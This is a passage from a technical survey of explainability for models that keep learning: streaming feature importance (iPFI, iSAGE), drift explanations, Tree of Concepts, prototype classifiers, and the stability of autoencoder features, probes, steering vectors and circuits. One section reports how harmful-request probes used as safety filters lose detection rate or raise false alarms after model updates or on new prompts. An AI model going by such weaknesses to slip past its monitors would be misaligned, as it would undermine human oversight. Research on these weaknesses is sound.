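When classes arrive in separate tasks, a team can save the model at the end of each task and compare later explanations with those of the saved model. An unbroken stream has no such stopping points. The model may update after every example, so last month's explanation describes an outdated version. The usual aim is therefore to keep the explanation current, because one that takes too long to produce can be as misleading as an inaccurate one.

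Suppose that birdwatchers send each bird's bill length and wing length, and the month, instead of photographs. The classifier predicts the species, receives the right answer, updates itself and discards the record. Its makers want to know which of these inputs it relies on now.

### Permutation importance, one example at a time

Shuffling one feature's values among the examples breaks the feature's link with the right answer. Permutation importance is the resulting rise in the model's error. The standard calculation needs the whole dataset, which a stream never provides. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, replace it with a small calculation for each new example. For bill length, the steps are:

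1. The current model predicts the species, and iPFI records the error.
2. iPFI swaps in the bill length from an earlier sighting, leaves the other measurements alone and records the error again.
3. The rise in error, d, is a rough estimate of the importance of bill length.
4. iPFI blends d into its running estimate, I.
5. The model learns from the sighting.

The blending is exponential smoothing:

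I_new = (1 − α) I_old + α d

If the swap raises the error from 0.1 to 0.7, d is 0.6. With α = 0.01 and an old estimate of 0.2, the new estimate is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.204.

The result describes how the model behaves across recent data, not why it made one particular prediction. It can therefore change when either the model or the data changes.

iPFI needs a store of earlier values for the swaps. Under uniform sampling, every past sighting is equally likely to supply the value. Under geometric sampling, iPFI keeps a store of L sightings, and each new one replaces a stored one at random. The chance that a stored sighting survives n more arrivals is (1 − 1/L)ⁿ, so with L = 100, about half the store turns over every 69 sightings.

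The choice between uniform and geometric sampling matters when the inputs drift. In a test on electricity-price data, Fumagalli and colleagues swapped the values of the most important feature with those of a random one partway through the stream. With uniform sampling, iPFI kept using values from before the swap, and its estimates no longer matched ordinary permutation importance recalculated at intervals. With geometric sampling, the estimates stayed close to the recalculated values.

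### What iPFI guarantees

The strongest guarantees assume that the model is fixed and that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Under these assumptions, iPFI on average underestimates the true importance by a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ after n updates. With α = 0.01, the shortfall falls to 1% after about 460 updates. The random error also depends on α, and with geometric sampling the bound on its variance includes a term proportional to 1/L, where L is the number of stored examples. A very small store may therefore leave noise that smoothing can't remove.

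For a changing model, the bound on the average error grows with the largest difference between the current model's outputs and those of any earlier version. The bound is useful if the model changes slowly or settles down, but it is too loose to be of much use just after a sudden change, when the team most needs a reliable explanation.

In the experiments without drift, Fumagalli and colleagues compared iPFI with the standard calculation on fixed models and five datasets. They scaled the importance scores to between 0 and 1 and added up the differences across all features. The median total ranged from about 0.01 on synthetic data to 0.13 on data from a bank's marketing campaign. The two sampling methods did about equally well.

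One drift experiment tested incremental permutation feature importance (iPFI) on 20,000 synthetic records, with the rule behind the labels changing halfway through. The labels depended first on age and salary, then on age and education. iPFI's scores began to shift immediately after the change. The scores also showed that the model used commission, which was not part of the rule but depended on salary.

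### Noise against delay

The weight α determines how quickly iPFI responds. If a feature's true importance jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, the average estimate n examples later is

0.8 − 0.6(1 − α)ⁿ

With α = 0.01, half the gap remains after about 69 examples and a tenth after about 229. A larger α closes the gap sooner but lets more noise through. If the individual estimates are independent with standard deviation σ, the smoothed estimate has standard deviation

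σ √(α / (2 − α))

Suppose each swap either turns a right answer into a wrong one (d = 1) or has no effect (d = 0). Then σ is 0.4 both before and after the jump.

| α | Half the gap remains after | A tenth remains after | Typical noise | Equally noisy plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 examples | 22 examples | 0.09 | last 19 examples |
| 0.01 | 69 examples | 229 examples | 0.03 | last 199 examples |
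| 0.001 | 693 examples | 2,301 examples | 0.01 | last 1,999 examples |

Reducing α tenfold makes the estimate ten times slower to adapt but only about three times less noisy. Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments. A popular bird app might receive 2,301 sightings within minutes, but sightings of a rare species could take years to reach that number.

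The true delay is longer than the table shows, because the model needs time to learn after a change and the store needs time to replace its old values. Running a fast and a slow estimate together is a precaution that takes little extra computation, since both can use the same predictions. If the fast estimate moves away from the slow one by much more than its usual noise, the model's reliance on that feature has probably changed.

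### Sharing credit among features

Permutation importance can miss features that substitute for each other. If a classifier can recognize a duck by either its flat bill or its webbed feet, scrambling one of them doesn't reduce its accuracy, so both can seem unimportant. SAGE, a method for fixed datasets, avoids this by using Shapley values, which average each feature's effect on the model's error over all the orders in which features can be added.

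Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, adapt this method to streams. For each new sighting, iSAGE draws one random order of the features, for example month, bill, wing. It starts from the model's average prediction, which it also tracks by smoothing. It then reveals the sighting's true values one at a time, fills in the features still hidden with values from stored sightings, and averages the model's predictions over several such fillings. Suppose the error goes like this:

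| Known features | Error | Credit for the newest feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | – |
| Month | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Month, bill | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Month, bill, wing | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The credits add up to 0.7, the full improvement over the average prediction. iSAGE smooths each feature's credit with the same formula as iPFI, so the total of its scores always has a clear meaning. For every sighting, iSAGE needs several predictions per feature.

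iSAGE has the same two versions as the Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared. The interventional version fills in hidden features from a single geometric store. For the observational version, iSAGE trains a small decision tree for each feature, which predicts it from the others and updates with the stream. Each leaf has its own store, so the filled-in values fit the known ones better.

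Muschalik and colleagues compared the versions on synthetic applicants who received a commission only if their salary was 75,000 or less. The interventional version showed that the model relied on commission, while the observational version assigned commission almost no importance. Exact observational values would probably assign it some, because a commission of zero indicates a high salary, so the trees may approximate those values only roughly. The interventional version is again the better choice for checking what an updated model uses.

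The guarantees for iSAGE cover only a fixed model and a stable data source. Under these conditions, its estimates approach the true SAGE values on average, with a variance proportional to α. Muschalik and colleagues say a theory for drifting streams would need strong assumptions. On fixed datasets, iSAGE's estimates matched SAGE's on average but varied more.

The iSAGE paper tested its method under drift by joining several synthetic streams, each with its own pretrained model and precomputed SAGE values that served as the correct answers. It compared iSAGE with SAGE recalculated over a sliding window of recent examples. When the streams switched often and the window held 1,000 examples, iSAGE's mean squared error was 0.038, while the sliding-window method's was 0.420, even with 20 times as many model evaluations. When switches were rare, the errors were 0.013 and 0.078. The sliding-window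 method sometimes reached the new values sooner, but during a transition it tested the new model on examples from the old stream. Because the models changed all at once, the test doesn't show how well iSAGE follows a model that learns gradually.

Two further demonstrations used more realistic data. In the electricity-price data, one feature has no values for roughly the first 20,000 records. Both iSAGE and iPFI showed the model starting to use this feature, a change that would not have been visible in a plot of accuracy alone. In a simulated water network, iSAGE divided a model's error among the pressure sensors, and the faulty sensor stood out.

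These are early results, mostly on small tabular datasets. Neither paper tested whether people understand importance scores that keep changing, though both call for such studies. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still says most explanation methods are designed for static settings, and warns that they can give outdated information when the system evolves. Much of the later work uses explanations to find out what has changed in the data.

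### Explaining the drift itself

A drift alarm signals that data have changed but often doesn't show how. In *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to tell whether an example comes from before or after the change. They then pick typical examples from the parts of the data that drifted and pair each with a similar one from the other period. In their illustration, a new building appears in a stream of webcam pictures, and the change is explained by two pictures from the same camera, one with the building and one without.

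They tested the idea on weather records by corrupting one feature in the later of two samples. When they set the feature to zero, the explanations always identified it. When they added random noise instead, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed features and false alarms, was 0.87. It fell to 0.80 when they wrongly marked 40% of the examples as unchanged. In a test on handwritten digits, the stream contained 1, 3 and 4 before the change and 7, 8 and 4 after it. The explanations showed every digit except 4, the only one present both before and after. The method needs a clear point of change, so it suits sudden drift better than gradual drift. It also explains changes in the data, some of which may not affect the model.

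*Explanation Shift*, the source of the earlier example of two features swapping ranges, describes a detector designed to find only changes that affect a fixed model. Without needing the correct answers for the new data, the detector calculates the model's attributions for that data and for a validation set, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is using its features as before. If it succeeds, the classifier's weights show which features are responsible.

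In one synthetic test, two unrelated features developed a correlation of 0.2. Separate tests on each feature detected no change, but the attributions had clearly changed. In another test, only a feature irrelevant to the target shifted, and the attributions stayed the same. A detector trained on the raw inputs would have raised a false alarm. The paper also reports results for a model trained on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes. Among the regions in the 2018 data, Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of how the model used citizenship status. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) extends the approach to LIME, another attribution method.

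Because it works without labels, the detector can't identify real drift, in which the correct label for the same input changes. After eBird split the Warbling Vireo, for example, a fixed classifier would still produce the same attributions for the same photographs, so the detector would report no change.

Changes in attributions also don't show whether the model has got worse. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) tries to identify the features whose shifts affected performance, and checks the result by shifting those features back and measuring how far performance recovers. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) follows how counterfactuals for groups of examples change over time, but calls comprehensive explanations of drift an open challenge.

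### Monitoring consistency

Some teams may want a warning whenever explanations become erratic, whatever the cause. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* proposes the Temporal Consistency Index (TCI) for this purpose. For each window of data, the pipeline takes the median attribution of a feature, Fₜ. It predicts this value from earlier windows using exponential smoothing plus a correction for any recent trend. It then divides the prediction error by a measure of the series' usual spread to get rₜ. The index is

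TCI = 1 − average of rₜ² / (τ² + rₜ²)

where τ sets the tolerance. An error of τ costs half a point in its window, and no error can cost more than one point. A perfectly predictable series scores 1.

The paper tested the pipeline on simulated data that alternated between stable and unstable periods. It trained two models on the first six of 24 segments and left them unchanged after that. Both ranked unstable cases above stable ones at least 93% of the time in every test window. But the attributions for unstable cases varied widely, and the index flagged the windows where the simulated data changed most.

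The pipeline can also score statements such as "for around half of the cases with a low x₁ and a middling x₂, x₁ counts against the unstable class". Scores for the selected statements ranged from 0.44 to 0.98. One statement scored 0.58 for a tree-based model and 0.46 for a neural network.

At full strength, the trend correction lets the predictor follow a steady trend without error once it has caught up, so a classifier that moved steadily from bills to ponds would look almost perfectly consistent. A team would still need a fixed reference to detect the shift. The index also calculates the usual spread from the whole series, so on a live stream its past scores would change as new data arrived.

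A consistent ranking of features doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation either. Ozechi followed a fixed fraud detector over four periods and found that its feature rankings in adjacent periods correlated at 0.81 to 0.83. But replacing the five highest-ranked features moved the detector's score 9.1% less in the last period than in the first. This may be partly because importance had spread beyond the top five. Detection also got worse over the same periods, so in this case the problem was visible in the detector's performance as well as in its explanations.

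Explanations can also show which past data an adapting model retains. *Challenges of Explainability in Continual Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Besnard, Doumard and colleagues, 2026) studies models that forecast groundwater levels and replay selected past readings. When attention scores guided the selection, two different networks tended to replay readings from similar periods. But saliency maps showed that one network used the whole input period fairly evenly, while the other relied mostly on recent readings. The study is exploratory and doesn't measure how stable these patterns are.

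### Tree of Concepts

Another approach is to build a model whose explanations use the same units throughout. Tree of Concepts, by Cho and colleagues, takes its units from a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a rule, such as "over 60, with high blood pressure and normal cholesterol". The method works in four steps:

1. It trains a tree with at most four levels of splits on the first batch of data, then freezes it.
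2. A small neural network learns to predict which leaf each patient belongs to, and outputs a probability for every leaf.
3. A linear layer turns these probabilities into a prediction, such as the risk of death.
4. For each new batch, the network and the linear layer train on an equal mix of new and stored records, while the tree stays the same.

The training loss adds the error in predicting the leaf to the error in predicting the outcome. The frozen tree can assign any record to a leaf, so it provides the leaf labels automatically. The method works on successive batches, so it is less strictly a streaming method than iPFI or iSAGE.

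Cho and colleagues tested it on three medical datasets. The heart-disease data had only 180 training records, split into three age groups, while the diabetes data had 150,000, split into four. The third dataset was MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, which they used to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data. They trained on 30,000 stays, divided either by year of admission or by age. The public release of MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, so it is unclear how they assigned stays to years.

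Each cell in the table gives average performance on earlier batches, then on the current one. All methods replayed stored records. The diabetes scores are F1 averaged over the three classes. The others are AUROC, the probability that the model scores a patient with the outcome higher than one without it.

| Method | Heart disease | Diabetes | Intensive care, by year | Intensive care, by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
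| Decision tree | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.35 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| XGBoost (many trees combined) | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.78 |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Tree of Concepts | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.80 |

Tree of Concepts scored best or tied for best in every column. However, its lead over XGBoost on earlier batches was only 0.02 to 0.04, and most of these scores have a standard error of about 0.02. Matching XGBoost is still impressive for such a readable model.

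The fixed rules don't prevent forgetting by themselves. Without stored records, the method's performance on earlier intensive-care batches fell from 0.78 to 0.57, while XGBoost reached 0.72. XGBoost also did better on the other two datasets when no records were stored. A hospital that can't keep old records would therefore lose much of the method's benefit.

### Do the predictions follow the rules?

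Cho and colleagues checked whether the network gave the highest probability to the leaf that the tree assigned. The network and the tree agreed for 81% to 91% of patients, depending on the dataset. For the rest, an explanation based on the network's top leaf would cite a rule that doesn't apply to the patient. Disagreements in which the network was more than 80% confident made up less than 8%. Unlike a wrong "webbed feet" score, these errors are easy to catch, because anyone can run the patient's record through the tree.

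Keeping the tree frozen helped both accuracy and agreement. When Cho and colleagues grew a new tree for every batch, performance on earlier batches fell from 0.80 to 0.73 for heart disease and from 0.59 to 0.49 for diabetes. Agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.69.

It is unclear whether the rules account for the predictions. If only the leaf mattered, the model should perform about as well as a decision tree with the same leaves. But when trained on all the intensive-care data at once, Tree of Concepts scored 0.86 and an ordinary decision tree 0.78. The leaf probabilities probably carry extra information about each patient, the same kind of leakage that affects other concept bottleneck models. However, Cho and colleagues report that using the tree's own leaves instead of the predicted ones makes little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the eight-point gap unless the ordinary tree was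 much cruder than the frozen one.

The 89% agreement in the heart-disease result is also easier to reach than it sounds. Each leaf had to contain at least 50 training records, so with 180 records in total, the tree could have had at most three leaves. Cho and colleagues haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the rules easier to understand or trust.

### Prototypes that accumulate along the stream

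Prototype classifiers can add new units while keeping existing ones stable. *Explainable Lifelong Stream Learning Based on "Glocal" Pairwise Fusion* (Loo, Liew and Wermter, 2023) describes ExLL, which processes each photograph once and uses a frozen, pretrained backbone. Each class has several prototypes, which are averages of the feature vectors of similar photographs. ExLL creates a new prototype when a photograph is closer to the class average than any existing prototype is, or farther from it than all of them. Otherwise, it adjusts the nearest prototype.

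ExLL explains a prediction by showing training photographs from the best-matching prototype, the runner-up in the same class and the closest rival class. It can also turn its prototypes into rules such as "if the picture resembles these, then it is an aqueduct". One such rule grouped aqueducts under clear blue skies, which would alert a reader that the model may be relying on the background.

ExLL reached 46.4% accuracy on photographs of 365 kinds of place, with the classes arriving one after another. The best alternative, which keeps one average per class, reached 38.7%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.4%. ExLL's lead was smaller on most other tests, and it ranked fifth of eight methods on a score that combines accuracy with size and speed. It also needs access to the old photographs to show its explanations.

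ExLL's averages give the latest of S photographs a weight of 1/S, unlike the estimates in iPFI and iSAGE or CoPE's moving prototypes. A prototype therefore becomes harder to move as more photographs are added. If it was formed from 1,000 white gulls, it takes 1,000 brown ones to move it halfway towards the brown gulls' average. This protects old knowledge, but the prototype can become a poor description of the gulls arriving now.

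*Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023) presents an even simpler design, IDEAL, which gives each image the class of the nearest prototype. A prototype can be a real training image. With a large frozen transformer, IDEAL reached 83.2% on CIFAR-100 as new classes arrived, compared with 65.9% for a published alternative. It reached 69.9% with a smaller backbone, so pretraining accounted for much of its lead. Angelov and colleagues acknowledge that prototype methods often rely on a similarity measure that isn't interpretable.

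### What a fixed interface cannot express

Fixed units keep old and new explanations comparable, but they can't represent some changes in the world. Suppose 20% of the patients in one leaf of a tree die. Later, a new treatment cuts the risk to 5% for half the patients in that leaf, while the other half become sicker and their risk rises to 35%. A model that uses only the leaf can't separate the two groups, and its explanation stays the same because the average risk is still 20%. If extra information in the leaf probabilities lets the model separate them, the displayed rule doesn't show why their predictions differ.

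The first batch of data also limits the rules. In one intensive-care test, the first batch contained patients aged 18 to 39. The tree could split on age only within that range, so its rules could never distinguish a patient of 50 from one of 85 by age. Tree of Concepts also assumes that every batch records the same features, so its rules cannot use a new laboratory test.

Frozen backbones have a similar limit. ExLL could add prototypes for the eastern and western Warbling Vireos, but no new prototype could separate the birds by song if the features describe only photographs.

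Cho and colleagues leave updating the rules to future work. Splitting a single leaf in two might be less disruptive than growing a new tree. Every patient in either new leaf would still satisfy the old rule, so people could translate between old and new explanations. eBird similarly keeps an "Eastern/Western" category for vireos that nobody can tell apart. A team could decide when to split a leaf by checking whether the model's errors within it have become predictable from the raw measurements.

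## Do features and circuits found inside a network survive further training or new data?

Named concepts and tree rules stay comparable over time because someone fixed them in advance. Most networks have no such units, so researchers look for structure in their internal activity after training. They mainly use four tools, each with a different claim behind it:

- For sparse autoencoder features, the claim is that the network's activity is a sum of many such directions, with only a few active at a time.
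- A linear probe that works well shows that the activity contains some piece of information, but not that the network uses it.
- A steering vector is a direction that a team adds to the activity to change the network's behaviour, so the claim is about cause and effect.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components or connections. The claim is that this subset is enough to produce a particular behaviour, such as recognizing ducks.

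A sparse autoencoder turns the activity h into feature strengths z and then tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. A probe computes a single score, w · h + b. In both cases, the parameters are fitted to the activity of one version of a network on one collection of inputs. Further training changes h for the same input, and new inputs can produce activity that the fitting never covered. Circuits also depend on the network version and the inputs, because a search scores components by running one network on chosen examples.

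### How much features differ between seeds

As with attributions, the first step is to measure how much results vary when the network hasn't changed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

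Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found far less agreement, with between 1.1% and 3.9% of features matching across seeds at the same cosine threshold. They also required matched features to be each other's nearest neighbours, but this probably explains little of the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches with a one-to-one rule.

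The amount of training data is a more likely cause. Borobia and colleagues collected activity from 1.5 million tokens for each network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma 2 2B, strict matches rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. The 5-million-token version already reconstructed the activity nearly as well as the 500-million-token one, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

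Feature stability also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three seeds at each of three settings for the number of features active at once. With 64 active features, 64% of all features reappeared in both other runs, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256, where most features had almost stopped firing. They could also predict from a single run which features would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.87. Features with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

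A feature that fails to reappear may still belong to a space that does. Suppose one autoencoder finds three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

The highest cosine similarity between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in their unstable features. Individual directions rarely recurred across seeds, but the lower-dimensional space they occupied was similar.

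The unstable features also contributed less to the network's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable features to allow for how rarely they fire. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

A low match rate after an update is therefore weak evidence of drift unless it is clearly below the rate for two seeds on the unchanged network. A high match rate can also overstate stability. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that one kind of autoencoder appeared stable because every run had the same starting point.

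### Pruning and the problem of a shared seed

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. Borobia and colleagues trained autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning. When a method called Wanda removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 66.9% of the original features had a match in the pruned network's autoencoder. When the smallest weights were removed instead, 52.1% had a match. At 60% pruning, the figures fell to 17.3% for Wanda and 1.2% for removing the smallest weights.

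Borobia and colleagues conclude that they are measuring real effects of pruning because the survival rate after light pruning is 18 to 29 times the match rate between seeds. But autoencoders for two different networks should not match far better than two autoencoders for the same network. The comparisons with pruned networks used seed 0, apparently for both autoencoders, so each pair of features probably started from the same random direction. Much of the 66.9% may reflect that shared start.

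This could also explain their most surprising result, that rare features survive better than common ones. After pruning removed the smallest 30% of weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most common fifth. In this type of autoencoder, training mostly adjusts a feature when it is active, so rare features may have stayed closer to their shared starting point. By contrast, Gerasimov and colleagues used independent seeds and found that the unstable features were the rarer ones. Comparing seed 0 before pruning with seed 1 afterwards would settle whether the shared starting point explains the result.

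Keeping the old autoencoder and running it on the pruned network avoids the seed problem. Google's published autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in the original network's activity unexplained, and 2.4% after the pruning method Wanda removed half the weights. Borobia and colleagues conclude that teams can keep using it. Yet the same pruning raised the network's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 64 to about 34,000. Since the autoencoder could accurately reconstruct the activity of a broken model, low reconstruction error appears to be weak evidence that features still do the same job.

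### Quantization with the autoencoder held fixed

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured its effect on individual features. One fixed autoencoder processed the activity of both the original and quantized networks on the same text, so random variation between autoencoder training runs can't explain differences in the features. A feature "survived" if its activation strengths in the two networks had a correlation above 0.9.

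| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma 2 2B: features surviving | Gemma 2 2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though nearly a fifth of its active features no longer met the standard. A team that checked only perplexity would have seen no reason to recheck its feature labels.

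However, the threshold is strict. At 6 bits, all of Gemma's non-surviving features still had correlations of at least 0.5, and the old label may well still fit a feature at 0.85. Duan also used plain rounding, while other quantization methods do more to limit the error. Features with high peak strengths survived most often. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest.

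### Old autoencoders after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights by training it on new examples, so it is closer to continual learning than compression is. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and followed it with fixed autoencoders. These are cosine similarities with the original network after 2,000 training examples:

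| Training data | Raw activity, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw activity, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The features changed much more than the activity they came from, especially in the late layer. This may be partly because these autoencoders set a feature to 0 when its input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a feature's input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its strength drops from 1.05 to 0. The cosine similarity between raw activity can also be misleadingly high, because a few very large coordinates dominate it.

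Chopra thinks the gap is a sign that fine-tuning rewrites particular groups of features. That may be right, but a random change of the same size to the network's activity might also have switched many features on or off, and Chopra didn't test this. A placebo update would be another useful control.

Other studies, most of which measured reconstruction, have found that old autoencoders transfer quite well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reviews several. Kissane and colleagues (2024) applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, and it preserved 98.85% of the model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. In the same test on the first Gemma 2B model, the base autoencoder transferred poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction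 was 7–8% worse in chat models, and that the old features were still relevant but fired in different patterns.

Late layers seem to be the most sensitive to further training. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a language model that generates text by gradually refining it, and compared autoencoders trained on the base model with ones trained on its instruction-tuned version. The two sets worked almost equally well at five depths but differed clearly at the deepest layer.

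These findings are compatible with Chopra's. An old autoencoder can accurately rebuild the new activity using a different mix of features, and the labels are attached to the features.

### Probes after an update

Some probes have kept working well after further training, even though a probe depends on only one direction and so could be more fragile than a whole dictionary. Tsatsos trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in four base language models. The 450 training prompts, from a collection called XSTest, used alarming words in both groups, such as "kill" for both killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

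The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. To see how much this ought to matter, suppose that the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, d widths apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If rotation by an angle θ is the only change and the groups are round clouds, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. After a rotation of 30 degrees, d falls to 1.57 and the AUROC to 0.87.

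The actual losses were smaller than the angles predicted. Across all eight successors, AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the available separation. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes ignored. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

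The probes' ranking of prompts survived the update better than the filter did, so a team may still need to adjust parts of the monitoring system. AUROC measures only the ranking, and a working filter also needs a cutoff. On a second collection of prompts, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. With the same cutoff, they flagged 38–68% in the reasoning models.

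Probes can also survive much longer training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. One type, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. In a second model, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so the probe's design also matters. The paper attributes the success to an invariant property of the architecture, but the probes could also keep working because later checkpoints inherit their weights from earlier ones. Testing the probes on a separately trained model with the same architecture would distinguish these explanations.

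This is compatible with the turnover Wilam found in neurons for Python elements, since a probe combines many neurons and can still work when individual ones change.

Measuring the similarity between internal directions is a poor substitute for testing a probe. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the size of the rotation and the change in accuracy. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between different language models and found that better alignment between the models did not mean better transfer.

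### Steering vectors after an update

The evidence on steering vectors is less encouraging. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve models' mathematical reasoning and then swapped them between related models. In five combinations, a base model given vectors from its instruction-tuned or mathematics-tuned relative gained 28–74% as much as it did from its own vectors. In a normal update, a team would move vectors the other way, from the old model to the new one, but the result shows that related models can share a useful direction without responding to it equally.

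A team can also write a steering vector into a network's weights. According to *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), later fine-tuning can bring back much of the old behaviour while leaving the edit largely in place. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but these changes were almost at right angles to the change that would have removed the edit (average cosine 0.07). Fine-tuning must therefore have restored the old behaviour by some means other than removing the edit. A team that only inspected the weights could wrongly conclude that the steering still worked, so it also needs to test the model's behaviour.

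### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Comparing circuits before and after training also requires a baseline, because different searches of the same network can find different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 searches of GPT-2, run with varying settings, for the circuit that makes it choose a later year when completing a range of dates. Of 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

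*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image classifiers became steadily more stable as the number of example images grew. Stability also depends on the network itself. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gave language models extra training to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Across three seeds, the circuits' typical overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) ranged from 0.53 to 0.83, depending on the task.

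*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls an estimate towards it. The base and tuned models shared 64–66% of their most important connections. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared 66–71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

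These percentages aren't directly comparable with the overlaps above. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their connections, their overlap is s / (2 − s), so sharing 65% gives an overlap of 0.48.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) tracked circuits across checkpoints as models learned mathematical tasks. Connections changed two to three times as much as components, so a list of a circuit's components may stay valid longer than a diagram of how they connect. Both kinds of change shrank as accuracy improved. Constant noise in the circuit search would not shrink in this way, so at least some of the early change was probably real.

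### Probes on new data

New data can harm a probe's performance more than new weights can. The base models' probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, the second collection that Tsatsos used. Each probe's AUROC fell by between 0.09 and 0.24, although its network hadn't changed.

Results on the new prompts also suggest that the probes detected the appearance of harm as well as harm itself. A classifier given only the text of each prompt scored 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from at least 0.15 to as little as 0.03. A cutoff that caught 90% of harmful prompts on XSTest caught only 19–34% of those on OR-Bench.

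A milder change in the data produced a better result. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on one set of four-choice questions and applied them to harder science questions. The probes for DeepSeek-R1 were 67.8% accurate on the new questions, with or without further training on 19 of them. Nineteen questions may have been too few to show what refitting could achieve.

### How Certified Circuits works

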